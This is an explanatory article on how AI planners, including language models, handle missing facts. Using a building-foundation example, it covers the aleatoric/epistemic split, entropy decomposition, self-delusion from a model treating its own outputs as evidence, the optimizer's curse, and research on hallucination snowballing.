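# Unknown facts in AI-generated plans: when to measure, ask or assume

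## What a plan assumes about the world

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a planner is any system that outputs such a sequence. Search programs did this for robots in 1970, and people now ask language models for plans as well. Every plan depends on facts, and some of them are usually missing when the planner starts. The planner can assume a plausible value for a missing fact and continue, or it can mark the fact as unknown and plan for someone to find it out.

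Take a building that is to stand on a plot nobody has surveyed. The ground is firm with probability 0.7 and soft with probability 0.3. Shallow footings, which are strips of concrete just below the surface, cost 10. They hold on firm ground, but on soft ground the building sinks unevenly and repairs cost another 40. Piles, which are long columns reaching down to a layer that can bear the load, cost 18 and hold on any ground. (The unit of money makes no difference.)

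| Foundation | Total cost if the ground is firm | Total cost if the ground is soft |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow footings | 10 | 50 |
| Piles | 18 | 18 |

A survey costs 1 and its result always matches the ground, so a builder who pays for it knows which column of the table applies before choosing a row.

Here is one plan for the job:

1. The ground is firm, so shallow footings are sufficient.
2. Pour shallow footings.
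3. Erect the building.

And here is another:

1. Ground strength is unknown. Commission a survey.
2. If the ground is firm, pour shallow footings. If it is soft, drive piles.
3. Erect the building.

The plan without a survey will turn out fine on seven such plots in ten, and the builder will have saved the fee. Its weak point is the opening line, which states a guess as a finding. A contractor who picks up the plan, or a second AI system that carries out the next step, can't tell that nobody checked the ground, and the builder can't see that there was a decision to make. The line could instead have read "we assume firm ground, nobody has checked, and repairs cost 40 if we are wrong". A builder might reasonably accept that gamble, because whether skipping the survey is a mistake depends on the prices.

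### Preconditions, observed facts and assumptions

In a construction plan, surveying the plot, pouring footings and driving piles are actions, and the goal is a building that stays up. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* defines an action by its precondition, which specifies when an agent can carry it out, and its effect, which is the resulting state. In the chapter's example, a delivery robot can pick up coffee only if it is at the coffee shop and doesn't already have coffee.

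For the building, it is more useful to define a precondition slightly more broadly, as a fact that must hold for a step of the plan to work. A builder can pour concrete onto soft ground and not see the damage until later. In experiments in simulated worlds, by contrast, an unmet precondition usually produces an immediate error message and wastes one move.

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program held a "world model", a set of logical statements about where the robot and the objects around it were. An action was available whenever a theorem prover could derive its precondition from those statements, so the program checked preconditions against the model rather than the world. If someone had typed "the ground is firm" into the model, the program would have approved shallow footings with a valid proof, whether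 or not the ground was firm. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished "operators", which transform world models during planning, from "routines", which make the robot move. The program deleted statements that an action might have made false, but it assumed that its initial model was correct.

In the standard textbook case, the starting model is also complete. The delivery robot's world has five features and 64 possible states, and the planner begins with a value for every feature. *Deterministic Planning*, the chapter around that example, lists full observability among its simplifying assumptions, along with a single agent, predictable actions and no outside events. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) defend such models in their textbook because they are relatively easy to build and use, but grant that most real environments break at least one of the assumptions. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning,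 and Learning*, which accompany that book, add that the resulting prediction errors are acceptable if they are infrequent and don't have severe consequences. Soft ground meets neither condition, since it turns up three times in ten and the repairs cost four times as much as the footings.

A fact is observed if a measurement, a record or a person's answer supports it. An assumption is a value that the planner uses for a fact it has not observed. "The ground is firm" will be true more often than not, but even when it is true, it is still an assumption if the builder relied on it without checking. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given the observations so far. Before the survey, the belief about the plot is 0.7 firm and 0.3 soft. Afterwards, one of the two has probability 1. The assumption "the ground is firm" leaves out the 0.3 probability that the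 ground is soft.

Qu (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Ask*, builds the difference into the plan by having a language model label every precondition as satisfied, violated or unknown. In the worked example, the task is to make a toy car out of a wooden table, and one candidate step is to cut the table legs into wheels. A saw is available, so that precondition is labelled satisfied. Whether the legs have a suitable diameter is labelled unknown, because the description of the table doesn't give the diameter. The example also shows that a label can be wrong. The precondition "legs are cylindrical" is labelled unknown, although on a plain reading the description rules it out by saying the legs are rectangular. Qu lists wrong labels among the method's limitations.

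The two plans for the building correspond fairly closely to two strategies that *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls aggressive and conservative. An aggressive planner assumes a value for every missing fact and plans all the way to the goal. A conservative planner relies only on facts that are in the problem description or that it has observed. These are rarely enough to plan all the way to the goal, so it plans towards a nearer point where it will see more. The paper compares the two in a text game in which a language model has to fetch a coin from a named room without knowing how the nine rooms connect. More than half of the aggressive planner's plans used a connection that the model had not observed, while the share for the conservative methods was close to zero. The difference came from the instructions, so the tested models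 can keep to observed facts when told to, at least in a game with nine rooms where the only facts to discover are how the rooms connect.

### How a language model writes a plan

A language model writes a plan piece by piece. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The software around it draws one piece from that distribution and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the plan is complete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats one step of an LLM agent as a single draw from the model's distribution, which depends on the goal, the earlier steps, the latest observation and the instructions. The draw yields the agent's written reasoning, its next action and some numbers that express how uncertain it is. If a plan contains "the ground is firm (confidence 90%)", the 90% therefore came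 about in the same way as the word "firm", and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it is reliable.

The output doesn't mark which statements came from the input and which the model supplied. Suppose the builder's brief gives the size of the plot but not the condition of the ground. The plan will then include the size, which the model has in effect copied, and perhaps a statement that the ground is firm, which the model drew because such statements are common in building plans. If the model's probabilities happened to match the plot's, and the software sampled from them unaltered, about seven runs in ten would state that the ground is firm and three that it is soft, all without qualification. Software that always took the most likely piece of text would produce "firm" every time. A sampled assumption is a value that enters a plan as one such draw and that later steps use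 as if someone had observed it. Wording also affects the output. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering independent actions changed a model's response, and concludes that planning with these models is at least partly a language task.

### What can be missing from a brief

Ground strength is a fact about the world, with a definite value that a survey will find. The brief might also leave out a user's preference, such as whether the owner wants a cellar, which a survey of the ground can't reveal. Or there might be an old mine shaft under the plot. Unlike the other gaps, this is a possibility nobody has listed. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 already add up to 1, so the belief leaves no probability for it.

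In philosophy, *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) similarly separates empirical uncertainty (about what is the case), normative uncertainty (about what is desirable) and modal uncertainty (about what is possible at all). The normative category fits the building example a little loosely. The cellar is a question of what is desirable for an owner who has not made up her mind, but for the planner it is another unknown fact, about what the owner wants. For planning, the practical difference between these kinds of uncertainty is where the answer can come from.

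*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can look for information in the wrong place, using an airline customer who wants to move to a later flight. One agent rightly asks what the customer prefers, but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another retrieves the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong one. Of the 19,022 steps the paper classifies from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 89.1% concerned information on the world's side and 10.9% information on the user's. These shares come from a setting where agents have a database to query, and they count every step equally, even though a single gap on the user's side caused the wrong booking.

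Li and colleagues' system also settles the user's goal first, because what is worth looking up may depend on it. If the plot's owner wants a light garden shed, ground strength may hardly matter, and a planner that asked her first would save the survey fee.

The hardest possibility to plan for is one that nobody has listed. Bradley and Drechsler start from the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out decisions in tables like the one above, with actions as rows and states of the world as columns. Savage's own example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He called such a case a "small world", meaning that one can list everything that might happen and what each action would then lead to. The building example is a small world by construction, because the repair cost is fixed and the ground is either firm or soft. A cautious builder could add a third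 column headed "something else", but would struggle to say what probability and costs belong in it. Bradley and Drechsler argue that one can often turn uncertainty about what is possible into ordinary uncertainty about what is the case, but that the new uncertainty is more severe, with too little information to support a precise number.

Engineered systems have the same limitation. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) presents a robot planner designed to extend its own model of the world when the model turns out to lack something. One of the paper's stated assumptions is that the task instructions already contain the missing concepts. The robot can therefore handle a kind of object absent from its model, as long as the instructions name it.

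### The question for a planner

A planner can't resolve every unknown before starting. The builder also doesn't know the depth of the groundwater, next month's price of concrete or the weather on the day of the pour, and no amount of measuring today will settle all of these. Caution can be inefficient even in the coin game. When Huang and colleagues gave the aggressive methods accurate statistics about how the rooms tend to connect, those methods needed around 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative ones and solved a similar share of the problems, though with more failed attempts, which in this game means walking into a wall.

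A planner has to decide which unknowns to resolve before it commits. For the plot, that depends partly on whether knowing which column of the table applies is worth 1. But a planner can only calculate this for something it has represented as unknown, and the plan that opens with "the ground is firm" treats the state of the ground as known.

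## Uncertainty that measurement can reduce

Somebody could find out some of what a planner doesn't know, but no available measurement would settle the rest. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give every answer a probability of one half. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have nothing to look up that would settle the coin toss.

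Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice) remains at the chosen level of description however much one learns. Most of the dispute over the two terms is about that level of description.

A single probability doesn't show whether measurement could reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a person who knows that a coin is fair with a person who considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, because the second person's possible biases average to one half. Likewise, if a plan gives a "50% chance of soft ground", the reader needs to know the hypotheses behind that forecast to tell whether a day of drilling would change it.

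### Splitting the entropy of a forecast

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability $p$ it is, in bits,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. Now let $Y$ be the outcome and $\Theta$ the hypothesis that is in fact correct. A classical result in information theory divides the entropy of the forecast into two parts:

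$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y;\Theta).$$

The term $H(Y \mid \Theta)$ is the average entropy that would remain after learning which hypothesis is correct, and it serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$ is the average reduction in entropy from learning the hypothesis, and serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. This decomposition is still routine, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses it.

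The builder has two geological maps of another district and thinks each is equally likely to be right. One shows an old riverbed, where 90% of plots are soft, and the other shows gravel, where 10% are. The forecast for a plot there is the average, a 50% chance that it is soft, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning which map is right would move the forecast to 90% or 10%, either of which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. So 0.469 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the remaining 0.531 are epistemic.

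Suppose instead that the maps disagree about the rock but both imply that half the plots are soft. The forecast is again 50%, and it stays there whichever map is right.

| What the two maps imply | Forecast | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% soft or 10% soft | 50% soft | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 50% soft on both | 50% soft | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

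The original plot has a 30% chance of soft ground, so the forecast has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The only hypotheses are "firm" and "soft", and the survey tells them apart without error, so all 0.881 bits are epistemic. A survey of the plot in the other district would be just as accurate, and it would also remove the 0.469 bits that the table lists as aleatoric. They are listed that way only because the calculation treats the choice of map as the one thing the builder could learn.

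### Bedrock, rain and a covered coin

The depth of bedrock under one spot is a single number that a borehole will find. Uncertainty about that depth has the features that *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) lists for pure epistemic uncertainty, including that it concerns a single case, involves a claim that is either true or false, and comes from missing information. But an engineer planning a whole housing estate may describe bedrock depth as varying at random from plot to plot, and under that description the uncertainty about any one plot is aleatoric, even though the ground is the same.

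Next month's rainfall, by contrast, can't be measured today, but data can reduce part of the uncertainty about it. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from historical records, and more records improve the estimate. It is less clear whether the remaining uncertainty is irreducible in principle. A blog post, *aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2019), raises the question of whether perfect knowledge of the starting conditions would make even the weather predictable, or the next card from a shuffled deck. This hardly matters to a builder, who has no way to get that knowledge. But a builder who can wait a month can remove the uncertainty by measuring the rain that fell.

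A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty. Once somebody has tossed the coin and covered it with a hand, the outcome is fixed and the uncertainty seems epistemic, because lifting the hand would now resolve it. The probability of heads is still one half, so a player who has to bet before the hand is lifted is no better off than before the toss.

### Labels that depend on the model

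*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) builds this dependence into its definitions. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if not. Under these definitions, the label describes the modeler's options at least as much as the ground.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reach much the same view from machine learning. In their example, two classes overlap when items are described by a single feature, so even the best model makes errors in the overlap. Adding another feature separates the classes. Firm and soft plots, for example, might be mixed together at the same elevations but separate cleanly when distance from the river is also considered. The uncertainty was aleatoric given elevation alone, and the added feature removed it. However, the richer model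 is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

A planner that can ask questions can change its own description like this at any moment. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, considers a chatbot whose user has left something out. The gap is irreducible if one takes the conversation as it stands, but reducible if the chatbot may ask a follow-up question. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, one could call the uncertainty aleatoric when the chatbot stops asking and epistemic again when it thinks of another question. So a planner needs a list of the possible questions and measurements before it sorts its unknowns into aleatoric and epistemic. Sorting them first and then asking only about the epistemic ones would be circular, because the sorting depends on what the planner can ask.

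It also needs to know which data would help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which more data of the usual sort never help. A comparable case would be a builder who wants to know about a plot in a valley but drills only on a hill whose geology is unrelated to the valley's. More holes on the hill would not reduce the uncertainty about the valley, but one hole in the valley would remove it. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the entropy formula, but not by the common definition, which counts as epistemic only the part that more training data would remove. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both, and proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

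Young anticipates the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, and replies that one then has to say which data, and that many systems in practice just collect more of the same. This requirement seems helpful for a planner, which would then have to name a measurement for each unknown it calls reducible.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues think engineers should separate the two kinds of uncertainty, even though they are hard to distinguish. In their example, a structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those four numbers are exactly right, the structure fails with a probability of about 0.27%. But they are estimates, and if the true average strength were 45, the probability would be about 1%. Reporting only one blended figure hides the fact that testing more material could change it. The paper recommends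 using sensitivity analysis to find which parameters most affect the failure probability, so that engineers know where to collect data.

### What the entropy terms estimate

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a different objection. Researchers often interpret the aleatoric term as the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the epistemic term as the uncertainty that the data would remove. According to the paper, both terms are only estimates of those quantities, computed from the model's current beliefs, and can be badly wrong.

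For example, suppose instead that half the plots are soft according to one map and none are according to the other. The forecast is then 25% soft, with a total entropy of 0.811 bits. Learning which map is right would reduce the entropy to 0.5 bits on average, so the formula puts the epistemic part at 0.311 bits. But the builder would actually be left with either 0 bits, if the map without soft plots is right, or 1 bit, if the other is, which is more uncertainty than the builder started with. If neither map is right, the numbers describe little beyond the builder's beliefs, and they leave out any unlisted possibility, such as the old mine shaft.

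Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on models simple enough for them to compute the right answer. The estimates could be far off when the model had seen few observations, and they improved as it saw more. The paper instead proposes stating three things before calling any uncertainty reducible: the loss from a wrong decision, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for gathering data.

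Still, mutual information did well in the same paper as a rule for choosing which data to collect next. It beat total entropy at this even in set-ups where it was the worse estimate of long-run improvement. The suggested explanation is that mutual information tracks how much a model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, and data collection is usually planned only a short way ahead. A builder who will drill once and then decide is likewise planning only one observation ahead.

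Critics also disagree about what counts as large epistemic uncertainty. The blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the hypotheses, as mutual information does, but nearly zero if measured by how many hypotheses remain. The original plot is very close to this case, and disagreement looks like the better guide for deciding whether to measure, since a single survey would settle the matter.

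A 2026 reply, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, tries to give the terms a firmer basis. It derives an aleatoric and an epistemic term from the loss that a model expects from its own forecasts, under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The entropy terms are a special case. Comparing the forecasts with reality requires a separate term, which one generally can't compute without knowing the truth, so Bickford Smith and colleagues' warning about trusting a model's own estimate still applies.

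### Disagreement among models and among samples

A neural network has no short list of hypotheses like the two maps, so engineers usually train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting values. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) defines the epistemic estimate as the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If two networks forecast 90% and 10% soft, the estimate is 0.531 bits, the same as for the disagreeing maps, but it is zero if both forecast 50%.

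In practice the two estimates are hard to separate. The blog post cites Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so an input that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance when the task contains a fair amount of real randomness.

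Networks can also agree for the wrong reason. Young ran an experiment with the same numbers as the disagreeing maps. The hidden hypothesis makes the outcome either 90% or 10% likely, and the available data give no clue as to which. Converted to bits, the true epistemic part is 0.531. An ensemble of eight small networks estimated it at about 0.33 early in training and 0.0005 by the end. Training rewards each network for the best single forecast, which here is 50%, so all eight converged on that. Their agreement makes the problem look like the table's bottom row, where there is nothing to learn, although one well-chosen observation would reduce the uncertainty a great deal. Checking the forecasts against outcomes would not expose the fault, because events forecast at 50% would still happen half the time.

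These were small networks on an artificial task, and large language models may behave differently. But size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which the epistemic estimate shrank as models grew, even when training data were scarce.

Training several large language models to compare them is expensive, so researchers often draw several answers from one model instead. Answers with the same content can be worded differently, so the semantic entropy method groups them by meaning before computing the entropy. "The ground is firm" and "the soil will bear the load" count as one answer. If all ten answers to a question about the plot fall into that group, the semantic entropy is zero. If seven mean firm and three mean soft, it is 0.881 bits. This figure measures total uncertainty,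 so it would be the same for a model whose training text contained conflicting reports about this plot and for one that had only learned how often plots in general are soft.

Ten matching answers from a model are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same parameters and training text. If building plans in that text mostly assume firm ground, the model may well answer "firm" ten times out of ten for a plot on a marsh. Drawing another hundred samples wouldn't remove that bias. Sampling can show that the model's answers are unstable, which is a good reason to check, but the plot still needs a survey when the answers agree.

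### What a planner can do with the distinction

Despite the trouble with the formulas, a planner can still make modest use of the distinction by noting which measurement would reduce each unknown and whether the result would arrive in time. The planner can order a survey of ground strength and ask the owner about the cellar. No measurement ordered today would reduce the uncertainty about rain on the day of the pour, so the plan has to work in wet weather or allow for a delay.

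Such a list shows which unknowns the planner could reduce, but not which are worth reducing. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a textbook page for engineers, gives the example of measuring a river's width. Each further measurement reduces the uncertainty but takes time and resources, until it is better to stop and work with a probability distribution. Even a first measurement can be worthless. If piles cost 9 instead of 18, they would be cheaper than footings on any ground, so the survey would still remove all 0.881 bits of uncertainty but wouldn't change the builder's decision to use piles.

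## How guessed facts enter a plan and pass as knowledge

With piles back at 18, the builder has something to gain from a survey, but only a plan that treats the ground as unknown will raise the matter. When a language model writes the plan, one sentence can close the question:

1. The brief doesn't mention the ground. The model draws the sentence "The ground is firm", which had a probability of 0.7, and the sentence joins the context, the text on which all later draws depend.
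2. The model writes the next step. In building texts, shallow footings nearly always follow firm ground, so it almost certainly draws "Pour shallow footings".
3. The model adds a cost. Footings on firm ground cost 10, so the plan gives 10.

The rest of the plan is sound if its opening sentence is true. The probability of a plan with footings was about 0.7 before the model sampled that sentence and close to 1 afterwards, although nobody had learned anything about the plot.

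A contractor who takes over the plan can't see that its opening line was a guess, and a confidence score would only partly help. *LProp* (2026), a paper on agents that work in many steps, points out that a score alone doesn't convey the alternatives. A contractor who reads "Firm (70%)" still doesn't know that the other 30% means soft ground and repairs costing 40.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives this kind of error from a small puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box has probability 1/2 of holding the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices, but not on what the expert knew. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box opened.

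As long as the model only watches, the expert's choice is excellent evidence. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1.$$

When the model has to choose for itself, it imitates the expert by drawing a box from its own prediction, which gives each box a probability of 1/2. If it draws box 1 and applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, even though its real chance of a prize is still 1/2. It would have done the same with box 2 if it had drawn that.

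The mistake is in the term $P(a\mid\theta)$. For the expert, who knew the answer, this is 1 or 0. The model's choice had the same probability wherever the prize was; call it $Q(a)$. Causal theory calls a choice made in this way, without regard to the hidden state, an intervention and writes it $do(a)$. With the correct term, the calculation is

$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{Q(1)\cdot\frac12}{Q(1)\cdot\frac12+Q(1)\cdot\frac12}=\frac12.$$

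$Q$ cancels, so the model's choice of box gives it no information, and it can learn only from the box's contents. The paper calls treating the choice as evidence a self-delusion.

The error can survive contrary evidence, as the paper shows with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A demonstrator, who knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, a model that counted its own pulls as evidence chose machine 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds, although machine 1 was the best and only five rounds paid out. If machine 3 is the best, the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull it, while a pull is a third as likely to fail. Each failed pull therefore doubled the model's odds that machine 3 was the best. One of the three runs with this error settled on the best machine. When the model treated its pulls as interventions,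 all three runs moved towards the best machine.

### From actions to written assumptions

The derivation is about actions, but Ortega and colleagues extend it to language models. The user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, and a model that doesn't distinguish them will treat its own words as evidence about the world. Applying this to an assumption in a plan takes a further step, since "the ground is firm" looks more like a report than a choice. But the model generated that sentence the same way it generates all its output, so the sentence is also an action. The training text also resembles the expert's records, because an engineer who wrote that the ground was firm had probably seen a survey that the text doesn't include.

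Suppose such engineers are right 95% of the time, on firm and soft ground alike. On reading an engineer's sentence "the ground is firm" about the plot, one should raise the probability of firm ground from 0.7 to

$$\frac{0.95\cdot0.7}{0.95\cdot0.7+0.05\cdot0.3}\approx0.978.$$

A model that reads its own sentence as if an engineer had written it also arrives at 0.978, when it should have stayed at 0.7. If the engineers were right only 60% of the time, it would arrive at 0.778. So the more reliable the engineers were, the more the model overrates its own guess.

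This describes an idealized model that predicts text perfectly and treats every word alike. Real models only approximate that, and further training can change how they use their own words. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, an expert reveals what the right action would have been, and the training penalizes the model for having given that action a low probability. The expert must be available during training and know the hidden facts. They call learning the same thing from stored records an open problem. Some planning systems handle guesses outside the model. The system in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) never uses an earlier guess as input to a later one.

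Another condition for the error is that the brief leaves the state of the ground uncertain. If the brief includes the survey report, the model's own sentence adds no information, and both formulas give the same answer. The error is small if the brief nearly settles the question, for example by mentioning that the neighboring houses stand on rock. There would also be no error if "the ground is firm" had been a stock phrase in the training text, used whatever the ground was like, because the sentence would then carry no information for the model to overrate.

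Some statements in a plan are true because the plan contains them. If the model writes "the footings will be 60 centimeters wide", later steps can rely on that width because the builder will make the footings that wide. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about the boxes. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, choosing a box would settle where the prize was. A plan can state a ground condition in the same way as a width, but the planner can decide only the width.

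### The reported cost and the real one

Suppose the model draws "firm" with probability 0.7, matching the plot, and then plans as though the draw were true.

| Ground the model draws | Actual ground | Probability | Reported cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm | 0.49 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm | Soft | 0.21 | 10 | 50 |
| Soft | Firm | 0.21 | 18 | 18 |
| Soft | Soft | 0.09 | 18 | 18 |

Over many such plots, the plans report an average cost of

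$$0.7\cdot10+0.3\cdot18=12.4.$$

A builder who learned the true state of every plot for free would pay exactly the same, using footings on the 70% that are firm and piles on the rest. So the reports look like the work of someone with perfect knowledge. But footings on a plot in unknown condition cost $0.7\cdot10+0.3\cdot50=22$ on average, which makes the real expected cost

$$0.7\cdot22+0.3\cdot18=20.8.$$

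The difference of 8.4 comes entirely from the 21% of plots where the model draws "firm" and the ground is soft. Each of these plots needs repairs costing 40. When the model draws "soft" and the ground is firm, the report is accurate, though the builder pays for piles the building doesn't need.

Driving piles on every plot would cost 18, so the sampling planner does worse than one that ignores the ground. Acting on a single draw, a method called Thompson sampling, is useful when choices repeat and the planner sees the results, but a building gets only one foundation. The inflated confidence also removes the reason to measure. If the planner is certain the ground is firm, it expects a survey only to raise the cost from 10 to 11.

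### Picking the cheapest of several plans

It seems prudent to have the model write five plans and take the best one. If each plan draws the ground afresh, at least one of them assumes firm ground with probability

$$1-0.3^5\approx0.998.$$

The reported cost is 10 for that plan and 18 for any plan with piles, so the cheapest plan nearly always uses footings. With more samples, the average reported cost falls from 12.4 to 10.02, while the average real cost rises from 20.8 to 21.99.

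Choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost leads to disappointment even when the estimates are right on average. Say three designs would each cost 20, and an estimator puts each at 15 or 25 with equal probability. At least one of the three comes out at 15 in seven cases out of eight, so the lowest estimate averages 16.25, but whoever picks it will still pay 20. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The problem is worse for the plot, because a plan with footings is estimated at 10 instead of 22 even before anyone chooses a plan.

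The five draws would be more useful if the planner priced both foundations under every draw, instead of pricing each plan only under the assumption it came with. Over many draws, the average price of footings would be close to 22, and the planner would choose piles. But five draws are too few to rely on, since all five come up firm about 17% of the time.

### Many assumptions in one plan

A real building plan also assumes things about groundwater, the access road, permits and suppliers. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$.

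*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a model that performs each step of a task correctly with probability $p$ and never corrects itself. The model's chance of finishing $t$ steps without an error is $p^t$. If each assumption in a plan has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right falls below half at seven assumptions. At 99%, it falls below half at sixty-nine. A modest improvement in the reliability of each assumption therefore allows a much longer plan.

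The formula holds only if the assumptions are independent. If all ten come from the same old map, they might be either all true or all false, and the probability that all of them hold is then 0.9 instead of 0.35. The average number of false assumptions is still one per plan. Under independence, a plan with errors usually has one or two, whereas with the shared map nine plans in ten have none and the tenth has all ten assumptions wrong. The shared map would also let the builder test all ten assumptions by checking it at a single point. Negative correlation would lower the probability that all ten hold below 0.35. If no two of them could be false together, exactly one would always be false, and no plan would have all its assumptions true.

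Language models' false statements seem to cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest models, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. This is partly because models know some topics badly and get everything about them wrong. When the paper counted only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio fell to between 1.08 and 1.71, still above 1 at every model size.

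### Experiments on models that build on their own errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether one can fly between two cities using a given list of flights. The models' first word was "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before they could have worked out the answer, and they then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor.

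When asked separately about the false justifications in their wrong answers, ChatGPT identified 67% as false and GPT-4 identified 87%, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of these claims. More likely, the models produced them to fit the first word of the answer. Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate sharply, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of this kind. All the questions in each set had the same correct answer, so the overall accuracy (40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4) may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes" or "no", a problem that doesn't affect the recognition rates.

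*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of a planner with an incomplete brief. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might ask how much profit a friend made on a house, and mention the purchase price and the repairs only later. In over 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance on six kinds of task was on average 39% lower than when the models had the whole instruction at the start. It was only about 5% lower when the models received all the pieces in one message, so rewording the instructions as pieces was not the main cause.

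The models' best results fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to the models filling in missing details themselves in early answers, then relying too heavily on those answers. Restating every requirement at the end and telling the models that their earlier answers were wrong recovered only part of the loss. The users were simulated, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than today's leading ones. However, the scoring favored the long conversations, because it counted the best of several attempts.

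In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations from a public collection of chats. A second model looked for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies and found some in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). The most common problem was sticking to an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. False facts carried over from an earlier reply, the problem closest to a guess passing as knowledge, turned up in 27 turns (3.7%).

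They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and repeated 96 of the flagged turns, and none still showed the problem. Part of that result was inevitable, because the earlier errors were no longer there to copy, but it makes it unlikely that the length of the conversation alone caused the problem. In a separate test on arithmetic problems revealed piece by piece, removing the models' earlier replies recovered some of the lost accuracy.

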